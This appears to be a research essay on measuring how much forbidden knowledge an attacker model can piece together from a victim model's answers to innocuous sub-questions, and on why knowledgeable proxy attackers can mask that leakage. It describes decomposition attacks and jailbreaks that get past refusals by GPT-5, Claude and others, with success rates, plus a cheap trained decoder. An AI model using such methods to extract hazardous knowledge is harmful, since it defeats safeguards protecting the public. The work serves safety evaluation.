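A tester concerned about novice attackers has good reason not to keep choosing stronger proxies. A frontier model may be able to piece together a transcript that would mean nothing to someone who has taken one chemistry course, because that person may not know which answers matter or notice when two of them fit together. Testing with a frontier model could then greatly exaggerate the danger and lead a company to block harmless answers that many people need.

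But a novice who can put sub-questions to one model can also paste the answers into another for help, and that second model may be an open-weight one with its safety training removed. The relevant reader is therefore the novice working with the best model they can get.

An attacker may be able to afford even a trained decoder. Fairoze and colleagues estimate that the queries needed to train a two-digit decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $54. Building the decoder takes skill, but it then works on Claude's replies to any user, so a skilled person could share it with people who couldn't build one.

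A novice with a strong model is still not the same as a strong proxy working alone, because the novice has to know what to ask for and decide whether to trust the result. None of these experiments gave a novice a transcript, so they can't show how much difference this makes. Panfilov and colleagues represented their human attacker by a single assumed test score, which doesn't capture how a person would use a model's help.

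A tester can reduce this uncertainty by giving the same transcript to a weak reader and to the strongest trained reader available, then reporting how much it helps each one. If the transcript doesn't help the strong reader, and that reader couldn't already answer correctly without it, it probably doesn't help a novice either. If it helps only the strong reader, the risk depends on how soon a novice could get a similar reader.

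## When the proxy already knows the answer

A proxy that already knows the forbidden answer may gain nothing from the transcript, even if it reads it perfectly, so the test can miss a leak that would help other attackers. Suppose a host is keeping the location of her party secret, but one guest has seen her boarding pass to Lisbon. The host's remarks about the weather, the language and the flight time teach that guest nothing new. If the host judged the remarks only by their effect on this guest, she might decide they were harmless and repeat them to everyone else, who would then work out where the party is.

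Masking occurs when a leakage estimate is low because the proxy already knew the answer. The measurement is correct for the proxy, which did gain very little, so a more careful test of the same proxy would give the same result. The tester's only mistake is assuming that a target attacker without that knowledge would gain equally little.

A proxy that reads poorly also gets a low score, but its probability for the right answer starts and stays low. If the proxy already knew the answer, that probability is high throughout. Reporting only the gain makes the two cases look the same.

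Research on reading tests has directly compared how much a passage helps a model with how much it helps people. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained some models to answer four-option questions about a passage and others to answer the same questions without it. On English exams for Chinese high-school students, the models scored 85% with the passage and 57% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. They then calculated how much the passage reduced the model's entropy on each question. They gave three graduate students the 50 questions with the largest reductions and the 50 with the smallest, first without the passages and then with them.

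On the questions where the passage reduced the model's entropy most, it raised the model's accuracy by 68 points and the students' by about 70. On those where it reduced entropy least, the model gained 3 points but the students gained 22 or 25 (the paper gives both figures). The model could probably answer many of the questions in this second set from its training, while the students needed the passage. The model's gain would therefore have been a good estimate of the students' gain on the first set but far too low on the second. The samples were small, but masking causes the same kind of underestimate in a leakage test.

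### How little room a knowledgeable proxy has

For a given starting probability, the leakage score, p_after × ln(p_after / p_before), is highest when the proxy ends up certain of the right answer. Setting p_after to 1 gives the ceiling:

highest possible score = −ln(p_before)

| Probability of the right answer before reading | Highest possible score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
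| 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

A proxy that initially gives the forbidden answer a probability of 0.95 can score at most 0.05, even if the victim states that answer outright. A reader who starts at 0.25 could score 27 times as much from the same transcript.

Suppose a tester uses 100 questions. Before reading the victim's answers, the proxy gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on 80 familiar questions and 0.25 on 20 unfamiliar ones. After reading them, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on all 100. Each familiar question scores 0.041 nats and each unfamiliar one scores 1.362, so the average is 0.31. A reader who started at 0.25 on every question and also ended at 0.99 would average 1.36. The proxy's score is less than a quarter of that, although both end with the same probabilities.

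The change in accuracy has the same problem. The proxy would get about 85 questions right before reading (the 80 it knows plus 5 lucky guesses) and 100 afterwards, a gain of 15 points. The other reader would go from 25 to 100, a gain of 75 points.

These starting probabilities are realistic for the WMDP benchmark. The best of the four open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* answered 86.4% of the biology questions correctly without help, so no transcript could raise its accuracy by more than 13.6 points. Masking may also help explain why Mistral-7B generally had the highest scores in the leakage study, since it may have started with lower probabilities on the correct answers.

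The study's entropy filter removes only the most extreme cases of masking. Liusie and colleagues convert entropy into an effective number of options, 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. This number is four when the proxy gives all four options equal probability, and falls to one when it puts all the probability on a single option. The filter drops questions with 1.19 effective options or fewer. If the proxy gives one option a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.37 bits, or 1.29 effective options, so all 80 familiar questions in the example would pass and the average would still be 0.31.

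A stricter limit would remove those questions, but it would also remove more of the questions on which the proxy is confidently wrong. Nothing masks the leakage there, because the proxy starts with a wrong answer and has plenty of room to improve.

### When knowledge raises the gain

A reader sometimes needs background knowledge to make use of a transcript, unlike in the cases so far, where readers who knew more always gained less from it. Suppose the host holds a party every year and tosses a coin to choose between Lisbon and Seville. This year she won't name the city, but she says it differs from last year's.

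| What the guest knew beforehand | Probability of the right city before | Probability after | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Last year's city | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 bit |
| This year's city | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |

Logicians call this an exclusive-or. The answer depends on two yes-or-no facts (whether last year's party was in Lisbon, and whether the city has changed), and it is Lisbon if exactly one of them is true. Knowing both facts gives the answer, but knowing only one doesn't help. The guest who knew last year's city therefore learned the answer from the host's remark, while the guests who knew less or more than she did learned nothing.

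A proxy with a lot of background knowledge can overstate what a novice would gain. If the transcript contains three of the four steps in an argument and the proxy can supply the fourth from its training, it reaches the answer. A novice with the same transcript may be stuck, or may not realise that a step is missing. If the novice can easily find the missing fact, for example by asking someone who knows it, the proxy's gain may still be a fair estimate of the novice's.

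This makes it hard to choose one proxy whose gain is sure to be at least as large as any attacker's. In their theory, Glukhov and colleagues account for this by calling a safeguard adequate only if the expected leakage stays under a limit for every attacker in a set whose members have different starting beliefs, whatever sub-questions they ask. Their experiment tested three proxies, each with one set of starting beliefs. The theoretical requirement also depends heavily on which attackers are in the set, because if the victim's answers settle the question, the score is −ln(p_before), which grows without limit as the starting probability falls.

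Human trials show both effects of background knowledge, though none of them gave people a transcript. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with access to language models did far better on most sets of tasks than novices with only the internet. On one test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 0.277 and those without scored 0.051. The exception was a long design task, on which novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. The researchers had given both groups the published paper that the task was based on, and they think this left the models with little to add, which would be masking in people. But a required part of the instructions was also missing for the human participants, so having the published paper may not fully explain the result.

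The same study shows that a model's score can be a poor guide to how well a novice does with a model's help. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the best model alone scored 0.211, while novices with models scored 0.278. A tester who used the model to represent the novice would have overestimated the novice's score on the first test and underestimated it on the second. These are final scores, not gains from using a model.

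Some missing steps are manual techniques rather than facts that could be written in a transcript, and a proxy that answers multiple-choice questions is not tested on carrying them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access to language models did not improve novices' completion of the main sequence of tasks. So few people in either group completed it that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

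### Guessing from the options

A proxy may have a high baseline because it can spot the right option from the way the test is written, even if it doesn't know the subject. *Deep Ignorance* used three models to find questions that can be answered this way, and they scored between 50% and 55% on the WMDP biology questions when given only the options. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, three months before the benchmark's public release, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

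The researchers then tested a model they had trained themselves. It scored 73% on the 405 questions that all three models had guessed from the options and 43% on the others. Versions trained without text on dangerous biology scored 34% to 35% on the other questions, not far above chance, but 49% to 57% on the guessable ones, so they could still guess many answers without that knowledge.

Answer length may be one of the clues. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined a small set of WMDP cybersecurity questions after an attempt to remove a model's knowledge of the subject. An attack on the altered model raised its accuracy again on 21 questions, and the right answer was the longest option in 52% of them. It was the longest in one of the other seven (14%), but the comparison is weak with so few questions. Other questions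 had wording that revealed the answer, much as anyone could guess what a switch labelled "dim lights" does.

A model that sees only the answer options can sometimes use relevant knowledge to choose correctly. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can without any relevant knowledge, just because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other items are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer it correctly. To distinguish these cases, the researchers ask the model to guess the missing question and have a judge compare its guess with the real one.

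In a leakage test, both kinds of inference raise the baseline and lower the ceiling, though neither would help a real attacker, who has no list of options. A proxy that reaches 0.80 by eliminating badly written options can score at most 0.22, even if it could not have answered the question at all without a list of options.

### Having seen the test

The proxy may also have seen the test questions during training, a problem called contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested for contamination by hiding part of each multiple-choice question and asking a model to fill it in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much more often on three existing benchmarks than on newly written questions. This suggests that the models had seen the older questions, though the new ones might be harder to complete for other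 reasons. WMDP was not among the benchmarks tested, but it has been public since March 2024.

Searching the web for the questions is a poor way to rule out contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested models' behaviour and put memorisation of MMLU's science and technology questions at 55.9%, about 38 percentage points more than a web search had suggested. Deleting exact copies from the training data isn't enough either. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, solution fragments and discussions of the questions may remain and can still lead a model to the right answer.

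That definition of contamination is broad enough to cover some ordinary knowledge, since a model that has read a discussion of a fact has in a sense learned the fact. The important distinction in a leakage test is whether the proxy's advantage extends beyond the benchmark. A proxy that understands chemistry will also know the answers to many forbidden questions that are not on the test, and so will an attacker with the same training. If the proxy has only memorised the test, its low leakage score would understate what even an identical model could gain from the victim's answers to other questions.

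### Refusing before reading

A proxy that can already answer a question may refuse to do so at baseline, then answer after reading the transcript. If the tester counts the refusal as a wrong answer, the measured gain will include ability the proxy already had. This makes the gain too large, the opposite of masking. Llama-3.1-405B's large gain in the test with GPT-5 as the victim came partly from such refusals.

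Suppose a proxy can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions on its own and, for simplicity, always gets the other 20 wrong. At the baseline it refuses 50 questions, including 40 it can answer, so it scores 40%. Given a useless transcript, it refuses nothing and scores 80%. The victim's answers contributed nothing to this apparent 40-point gain.

Studies score refusals in different ways. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* scored models' refusals as 0 on its long design task, while *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) leaves refused runs out of its pass rate. Leaving them out works in the example above, because the proxy got 40 of its 50 baseline answers right, or 80%, and so shows no gain. But if all 50 refusals had been on questions it knew, its baseline would have been 30 out of 50, or 60%, and it would still show a false gain of 20 points. Comparing only the questions that the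 proxy answered both times removes the error in either case, but makes the test smaller.

Asking for a letter usually avoids refusals, but the exact instructions matter. Epifantsev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions it usually refused in open form. When the prompt showed the four options but didn't tell the model to reply with a single letter, the model gave a probability of roughly 0.34 to 0.52 to the word that begins most of its refusals. With that instruction, the probability fell to about 0.05.

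This can distort the leakage score even if the proxy never writes out a refusal. Suppose the proxy puts half of its probability on the start of a refusal and 0.40 on the right letter, which is 80% of what remains. After it reads a useless transcript, the probability of a refusal falls to zero and that of the right letter rises to 0.80. The score is 0.55 nats, although the proxy's preference among the four answers hasn't changed. The tester can prevent this by dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four letters, which gives 0.80 both times and a score of 0.

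### Why a better reader can make masking worse

A more capable reader usually knows more too, because developers improve models partly by training larger ones on more text, which teaches them both facts and how to combine them. The 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 53% on the WMDP biology questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 82% in the leakage study, and the much larger Llama 4 Maverick scored 86%. The tests were not identical, but the more capable models clearly had less room to improve.

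Better reasoning raises the baseline even when a model has learned no new facts. A model that can combine the victim's answers can also combine facts it has already learned, and may work out the forbidden answer unaided. Letting a proxy write out its reasoning could therefore help it draw more from the victim's answers but also mask more of the leakage. Training the proxy on transcripts could also mask leakage if the training and test questions overlap, because the proxy may memorise the forbidden answers instead of learning to infer them from the transcripts.

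The table shows how these effects might combine when three proxies read the same transcript, which settles the question. The numbers are invented.

| Proxy | Probability before | Probability after | Leakage score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The strong proxy reads best but has the lowest score. A tester who replaced the moderate proxy with the strong one would see the estimate fall by three-quarters and might credit the victim's safeguards for the drop. Choosing the highest-scoring proxy would select the moderate one, but its score of 0.36 is still far below the 1.36 for a reader who starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.99.

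Fairoze and colleagues avoided this trade-off because they chose the secrets themselves. No model has prior knowledge of the random digits in the victim's instructions, so a better decoder could only raise the estimate. Their small trained model also detected far more of a user's facts than DeepSeek-R1 did. Prior knowledge could not have lowered DeepSeek-R1's score, because the researchers chose at random which facts to give the victim. A tester measuring leaks of hazardous knowledge can't choose the facts of chemistry at random, so they need a proxy that can interpret answers as well as a strong model but lacks its prior knowledge.

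## Ways to keep a capable proxy from knowing the answer

A tester can try to keep a capable proxy's knowledge out of the test by choosing questions that the proxy gets wrong, telling it to ignore that knowledge, removing the knowledge from the model, or asking about facts that no model could have learned. Each method has to do this without damaging the proxy's ability to read.

### Choosing questions the proxy gets wrong

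Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test from questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not answer, then used that model as the proxy. (The paper is a revision of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, the study in which GPT-5's answers helped Llama-3.1-405B a great deal and Qwen3-235B not at all.) Their measure is the difference between two success rates:

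uplift = success rate with the victim's help − the proxy's success rate when it answers directly

They argue that the WMDP questions are unsuitable as they stand because victim models rarely refuse them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them. An attacker who can get an answer by asking directly has no reason to piece it together. Glukhov and colleagues had partly avoided this problem by using only questions that a safety filter would have blocked.

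Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, then applied three filters to the results.

| Stage | What a question needed to pass | Biology questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | – | 4,800 |
| Has an answer | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same option | 4,042 |
| Is forbidden | Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it | 1,227 |
| Is hard | Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B got it wrong in at least 4 of 5 runs | 50 |

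(The paper's appendix instead describes three rounds of writing and a total of 7,500 candidates. On either count, about 1% or fewer were kept.) The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions, on which the gains were smaller.

The proxy then attacked seven victims, calling each at most 12 times per question. In one version of the attack, the researchers first trained the copy of Qwen that wrote the sub-questions, using 700 examples that o3-mini had written for harmless exam questions. The table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions answered correctly. The second column shows the score when the researchers asked the victim the forbidden questions directly, and the third shows the score for the best of four jailbreaks.

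| Victim | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Sub-questions | Sub-questions from trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

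Some direct scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. GPT-5 refused almost every forbidden question and resisted the jailbreaks well, but it answered 48.3% of the sub-questions, and those answers raised the proxy's score to 45.3%. The sub-questions made little difference for o3-mini, which mostly answered the forbidden questions when asked directly.

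Brown and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the victim's answers or just from working in steps. With GPT-4.1 as the victim and Mixtral as the proxy, using more sub-questions raised accuracy on the new questions. On ordinary WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 does not refuse, using sub-questions gave lower accuracy than asking directly. Brown and colleagues conclude that splitting up a question is not a generally better way to solve it, so the gains must come from the victim. This evidence is suggestive, but passing a strong model's knowledge through a weaker one would probably lower accuracy even if working in steps helped the weaker model.

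They tested this better in another experiment, where Qwen2.5-7B wrote sub-questions, answered them itself and combined its own answers. The belief-based leakage study lacked this control. Qwen scored between 28% and 33%, depending mainly on the number of sub-questions, so working in steps added at most a few points over guessing. In the standard attack, GPT-5's answers added 12 to 18 points over this control.

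The control also matters because of how the researchers picked the questions. A model that guesses at random among four options will get at least four out of five runs wrong 63% of the time, so a question can pass the last filter without being especially hard. The filter does remove what the proxy reliably knows. A question that a model gets right half the time passes in 19% of cases, and one that it gets right three-quarters of the time passes in under 2%. But the baseline has to come from fresh runs, not the five used for filtering. On the questions that pass, a random guesser averages 12.5% in those five runs, because the filter removed every question it guessed right more than once. In new runs it averages 25%. A tester who compared the two would report a gain of 12.5 points even if the transcript were blank.

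The filter is also more likely to keep questions on which the proxy strongly favors a wrong answer. A question that a model answers correctly only 5% of the time passes the filter 98% of the time. On such questions the average log ratio overstates leakage, as it did for the guest who was nearly sure the party was in Rio.

Nobody independently checked the answers to the 50 questions. The answer key is whatever three strong models agreed on, and one of those models wrote the questions. If all three share a mistake, a proxy that learns the truth from the victim is marked wrong. Brown and colleagues have some evidence that the questions measure real ability. Across ten models, the rank correlation between scores on their questions and general ability in biology was 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions. However, an answer key containing mistakes that strong models share would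 also produce that pattern.

The margin of error is also wide with only 50 questions. The paper reports GPT-5's result as 45.3% plus or minus 2.5 points, but that margin seems to reflect only variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If the 50 questions are a sample of all the questions an attacker might ask, the standard error is about 7 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 31% to 59%. Comparisons between two attacks on the same questions are more reliable, but a difference of 5 points is still small.

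The biggest limitation is that the questions are hard only for weak models. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four larger proxies, using six sub-questions per question. The figures are shares of questions answered correctly, and an asterisk marks those derived from other figures in the paper.

| Proxy | Alone | With GPT-5 | Gain | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
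| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.50* | 0.76 | 0.26* | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

With GPT-5's answers, all four proxies finished between 0.71 and 0.78. Their gains differ mostly because their starting scores differed, and Kimi K2 and Llama started low partly because of refusals. The test also built in masking for Qwen3-235B, since a question stayed in the set only if a Qwen3 model had chosen the accepted answer.

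Selecting questions that the proxy gets wrong works only when the proxy is much weaker than the models that supply the answers. The proxy then doesn't know the answers, but it also reads only as well as a 7-billion-parameter model. A stronger proxy would need questions that strong models get wrong, so testers could no longer rely on agreement among strong models to identify the right answer. Experts would have to write the questions and check the answers, and they would have fewer usable questions with each new generation of models.

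### Telling the proxy to ignore what it knows

Telling a strong model to answer as someone who doesn't know the subject would take far fewer resources. Researchers who use models to imitate survey respondents and students have tested whether this works.

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had five commercial models play survey respondents with little knowledge of a subject. The respondents rated obscure but real things, such as food additives, brands and skincare ingredients, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. In the main condition, the prompt stated that the respondent had never heard of the item. A model that could set its knowledge aside should have rated the real item and its invented counterpart about the same.

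Across all five models, real items with a good record scored an average of 0.324 points higher than their twins, with a 95% interval of 0.243 to 0.407. The gap was positive for every model, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins. Yet the instruction had seemed to work when the researchers asked the respondents whether they knew the real items. Two of the models answered 96 such questions each and never claimed to know an item.

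For items with a bad record, the average gap between real items and their twins was close to zero because two opposite effects cancelled out. Real items scored 0.359 below their twins when the question asked about the hazard itself, as with household chemicals, and 0.438 above them when it asked about something less direct, such as whether the respondent would buy from a company. A tester who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the models had lost their knowledge of the real items.

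These effects are modest. Models playing experts rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones, so the instruction suppressed most of the knowledge. Some of the remaining gap may come from the names, since a real name can sound more plausible than an invented one. The results also may not carry over to forbidden questions, which have right answers, because ratings are opinions. Still, the study shows that a proxy's claim not to know something is poor evidence that the knowledge has stopped affecting its answers.

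A leakage test adds a further difficulty, because the proxy has to play ignorant at the baseline and then learn from the transcript. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested something very similar. They told seven models to play a student who had given a certain wrong answer to a maths problem, then gave the "student" one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback dealt with the misconception behind the answer. Misaligned feedback dealt with a different misconception from the same area of maths. Generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. A student with a real misconception should change to the right answer mainly after targeted feedback, so the researchers calculated:

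selective flip score = correction rate after targeted feedback − average correction rate after the other two kinds

The table shows the results for four of the models on one set of arithmetic problems.

| Model | Corrected after targeted feedback | After misaligned feedback | After generic feedback | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
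| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models corrected themselves at nearly the same rate whatever the feedback said. The better a model was at solving the problems, the less the content of the feedback mattered. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant, or to explain the mistaken reasoning first, hardly helped, although several explained the reasoning well. In one case, a model that received misaligned feedback used its own knowledge to correct itself with an idea that appeared only in the targeted feedback.

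The study included no real students, so its comparison with them is incomplete. Some students would find their mistake as soon as a teacher told them they had made one. The prompt also gave the models the wrong answer without naming the misconception behind it. GPT-OSS-120B started with the wrong answer to each question and got 93% right after generic feedback. If that feedback is treated as a transcript with nothing useful in it, a tester who took the pretended ignorance as the baseline would still report a gain of 93 points.

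The tester could subtract the gain that a useless transcript produces, as the selective flip score does. This removes the false gain but leaves a difference of only 3 points between the useful and useless transcripts. The proxy's knowledge still masks the leakage, as it did before the role-play.

Training works better than instructions. Do and colleagues trained two small models on examples of students who changed their minds only after relevant feedback. On the arithmetic problems, the selective flip score rose by 0.555 for Qwen3-4B and 0.447 for Llama 3.1 8B. On a second set, it rose by 0.250 and 0.090. But these examples taught the models to give the right answer when the feedback was relevant, even if it didn't contain enough to work the answer out. A proxy trained this way might still fill in missing steps from its own knowledge whenever a transcript looked relevant, and the tester would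 count those steps as leakage.

### Taking the knowledge out of the model

A developer can keep a model from learning a subject by leaving texts about it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on data filtered this way scored not far above chance on the WMDP biology questions that were hard to guess from the answer options alone.

The same paper reports that the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. This is a weakness in a safeguard, since an attacker could give the model a search tool. But it suits a tester, who wants a proxy that lacks the knowledge at baseline and can take it in from a transcript.

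A filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters is unlikely to be good at combining several facts that each give away only part of the answer, which is harder than using a fact given in the prompt. A larger filtered model should understand text better, but the developer would have to train it from scratch. Filtering may also remove more than the tester intends. A model trained on no text about a field may lack its vocabulary, so it may fail to follow a transcript that a biology graduate would find easy. It could then be a reasonable stand-in for a novice but a poor one for an expert.

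Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from a finished model, which can be a strong one. The unlearned 70B Llama model that Glukhov and colleagues used as a victim looks promising from its test scores. It did far worse on the WMDP biology questions after unlearning but kept most of its general ability.

But good general scores don't show that the model can still read about the subject it has unlearned. The method in that study, RMU, trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity and harmless text does not. The transcript in a leakage test is about the same subject or a close one, so it may set off the disruption. The proxy may then read the transcript poorly, which would make the victim look safer than it is. A tester can check for this damage by giving the proxy a passage that states the answer outright and seeing whether it still chooses the wrong option.

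Unlearning may also hide knowledge without removing it. An attack can bring some of it back, as happened with the WMDP cybersecurity questions discussed earlier. A transcript might do the same by accident, if a few related facts are enough to restore what the model had learned. The proxy's score would then rise, and the tester would mistake the proxy's own knowledge for information leaked by the victim. Transcripts on the same subject that don't help answer the question would help detect this, because they should not raise the score of a proxy that lacks the knowledge.

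Filtering is therefore the better way to make a proxy, but it costs more and has so far produced small models. Unlearning can start from a strong model, but it makes both low and high scores harder to interpret.

### Using facts that no model could have learned

A tester can leave the proxy as it is and change the secret instead. Fairoze and colleagues used random digits as the secret. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used personal facts to test assistants that remember things about their users.

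They invented ten people and gave each one a memory of 27 ordinary statements about their work, habits and plans. To this they added three records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. An assistant then used the memory to answer a routine message, such as a request from a colleague who was booking a hotel. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the writer. (The paper's formal definition also gives this model the incoming message, but the prompts in its appendix do not.)

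The assistant also answered the same message without the three records in its memory. The researchers subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the sensitive fact from these control replies:

inferential leakage = share of cases guessed with the records − share guessed without them

The tester can compare how often the guesser is right when the assistant had the sensitive records with how often it is right when the assistant did not. This gives a better baseline than the guesser's answer before it has read anything, because the two sets of replies differ only in whether the assistant had the records. Lucky guesses, common conditions and clues from the rest of the person's life affect both rates, so they largely cancel out. The guesser can be as capable as the tester wants, because it could not have learned in training which fact the researchers assigned to an invented person.

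Huang and colleagues counted a reply as direct leakage if it named the sensitive fact or used a synonym. They tested each assistant with an ordinary prompt and with one that told it not to share sensitive details the recipient didn't need. They scored only cases where the assistant could do its job without revealing the fact, and the table gives percentages of those cases.

| Assistant | Direct, ordinary prompt | Inferential, ordinary prompt | Direct, privacy prompt | Inferential, privacy prompt |
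|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 | 55.7 | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 |

With the privacy prompt, three assistants named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but the guesser still worked it out in 16% to 25%. In one example with the ordinary prompt, the assistant asked the hotel for a refrigerator to store insulin. The assistant never mentioned diabetes, but the guesser's first guess was diabetes. It didn't guess diabetes from any of the five control replies.

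That example also shows that direct leakage is defined narrowly. A request to store insulin counts as inferential leakage, as does a request for a kosher meal, though most people would say that these requests reveal a diagnosis and a religion. Some of the gap between the columns is therefore information that the assistant nearly stated.

The percentages also depend on how many replies the guesser saw. The researchers collected five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them gave the fact away. A figure of 25% could therefore mean a rate of about 6% per reply if the replies leaked independently, or close to 25% if the same cases leaked every time. On the other hand, the guesser had no training on the assistants' replies, and a trained reader might have found more leaks.

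Huang and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1 Sol records that never named the condition. With the privacy prompt, the guesser's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, almost the same as the 21.0% for the usual records. Having the assistant reason more cut direct leakage under the ordinary prompt from 18.1% to 4.9%, but inferential leakage on the first guess fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) designed secrets that an attacker can learn only by combining answers. They wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table of invented data. One agent might match customer numbers to names, another might match them to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. No table is sensitive by itself, but together they might show that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition has been monitoring his heart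 at home. Each sensitive scenario has a harmless counterpart, in which the combined tables reveal something that doesn't need protecting.

In Patil and colleagues' test, the attacker, Qwen3-32B, cannot have learned the tables in training. It is also given a correct plan for what to ask, so it can't miss a leak by failing to think of the right questions. The test records separately whether the attacker obtained every intermediate fact and whether it reached the right conclusion. If it obtained all the facts but reached the wrong conclusion, it misinterpreted them. If it didn't obtain them all, the defending agents may have refused to answer, or the attacker may have carried out the plan badly.

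The harmless scenarios can show how often the attacker fails when there is nothing to block, a use the paper does not discuss. When the defending agents were copies of Qwen3-32B with no special defence, the attacker failed to learn the secret in 31.1% of sensitive scenarios, which the paper calls the blocking rate, and also failed in 31.1% of harmless ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro defending, both rates were 34.1%. These defenders may have blocked nothing, and the attacker may have just made mistakes in about a third of cases. GPT-5 did protect the secrets, since the attacker failed in 70.5% of sensitive scenarios and 36.4% of harmless ones. Reporting only the blocking rate would have credited the first two models with protection that might not hold against a better attacker.

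When Patil and colleagues told the defending agents to consider what the attacker might be working out, the attacker failed in 89% to 97% of sensitive scenarios. It also failed more often in harmless scenarios, up to 47% of the time with Gemini. Qwen3-32B was both the attacker and the judge, so the two may have had the same blind spots.

It is hard to invent a fact that the proxy doesn't already know. Lee and colleagues generated 1,158 invented names for their survey and had to discard 697, or 60%, because at least one model claimed to recognise the name. Those claims may have been false, but a tester can't easily tell a false claim from one based on a real product with a similar name. Invented names can also carry information. With no role to play, the models rated the invented twins of well-regarded items 0.791 points higher than those of badly regarded ones. A tester who invents a secret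 should still measure a baseline, because the proxy may guess part of the secret from how it sounds.

The tester can also ask about events that happened after the proxy's training ended, since the proxy can't have memorised them. Unlike invented facts, these are true, but they can be predictable. For example, a model trained before an election may have a good idea of who will win. The victim also has to know about the event, so it needs more recent training, a search tool or a prompt that describes what happened. The questions go out of date too, because newer, more capable proxies will often have read about the events in training. Random and invented facts last longer, provided the tester keeps them unpublished.

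### From invented facts to real science

Suppose the host holds her party in one of four towns in an invented country. No guest can know from experience where it is, but her remarks about the weather and the language also mean nothing to them, because they don't know the country's geography. The tester has to supply a guidebook, and can therefore control how much background knowledge each guest has, which isn't possible with real cities. A guest with the whole guidebook stands for an expert, and one with a few pages stands for a novice. The tester can then see how much the same proxy's gain changes with background knowledge, without looking for several models that happen to know different things.

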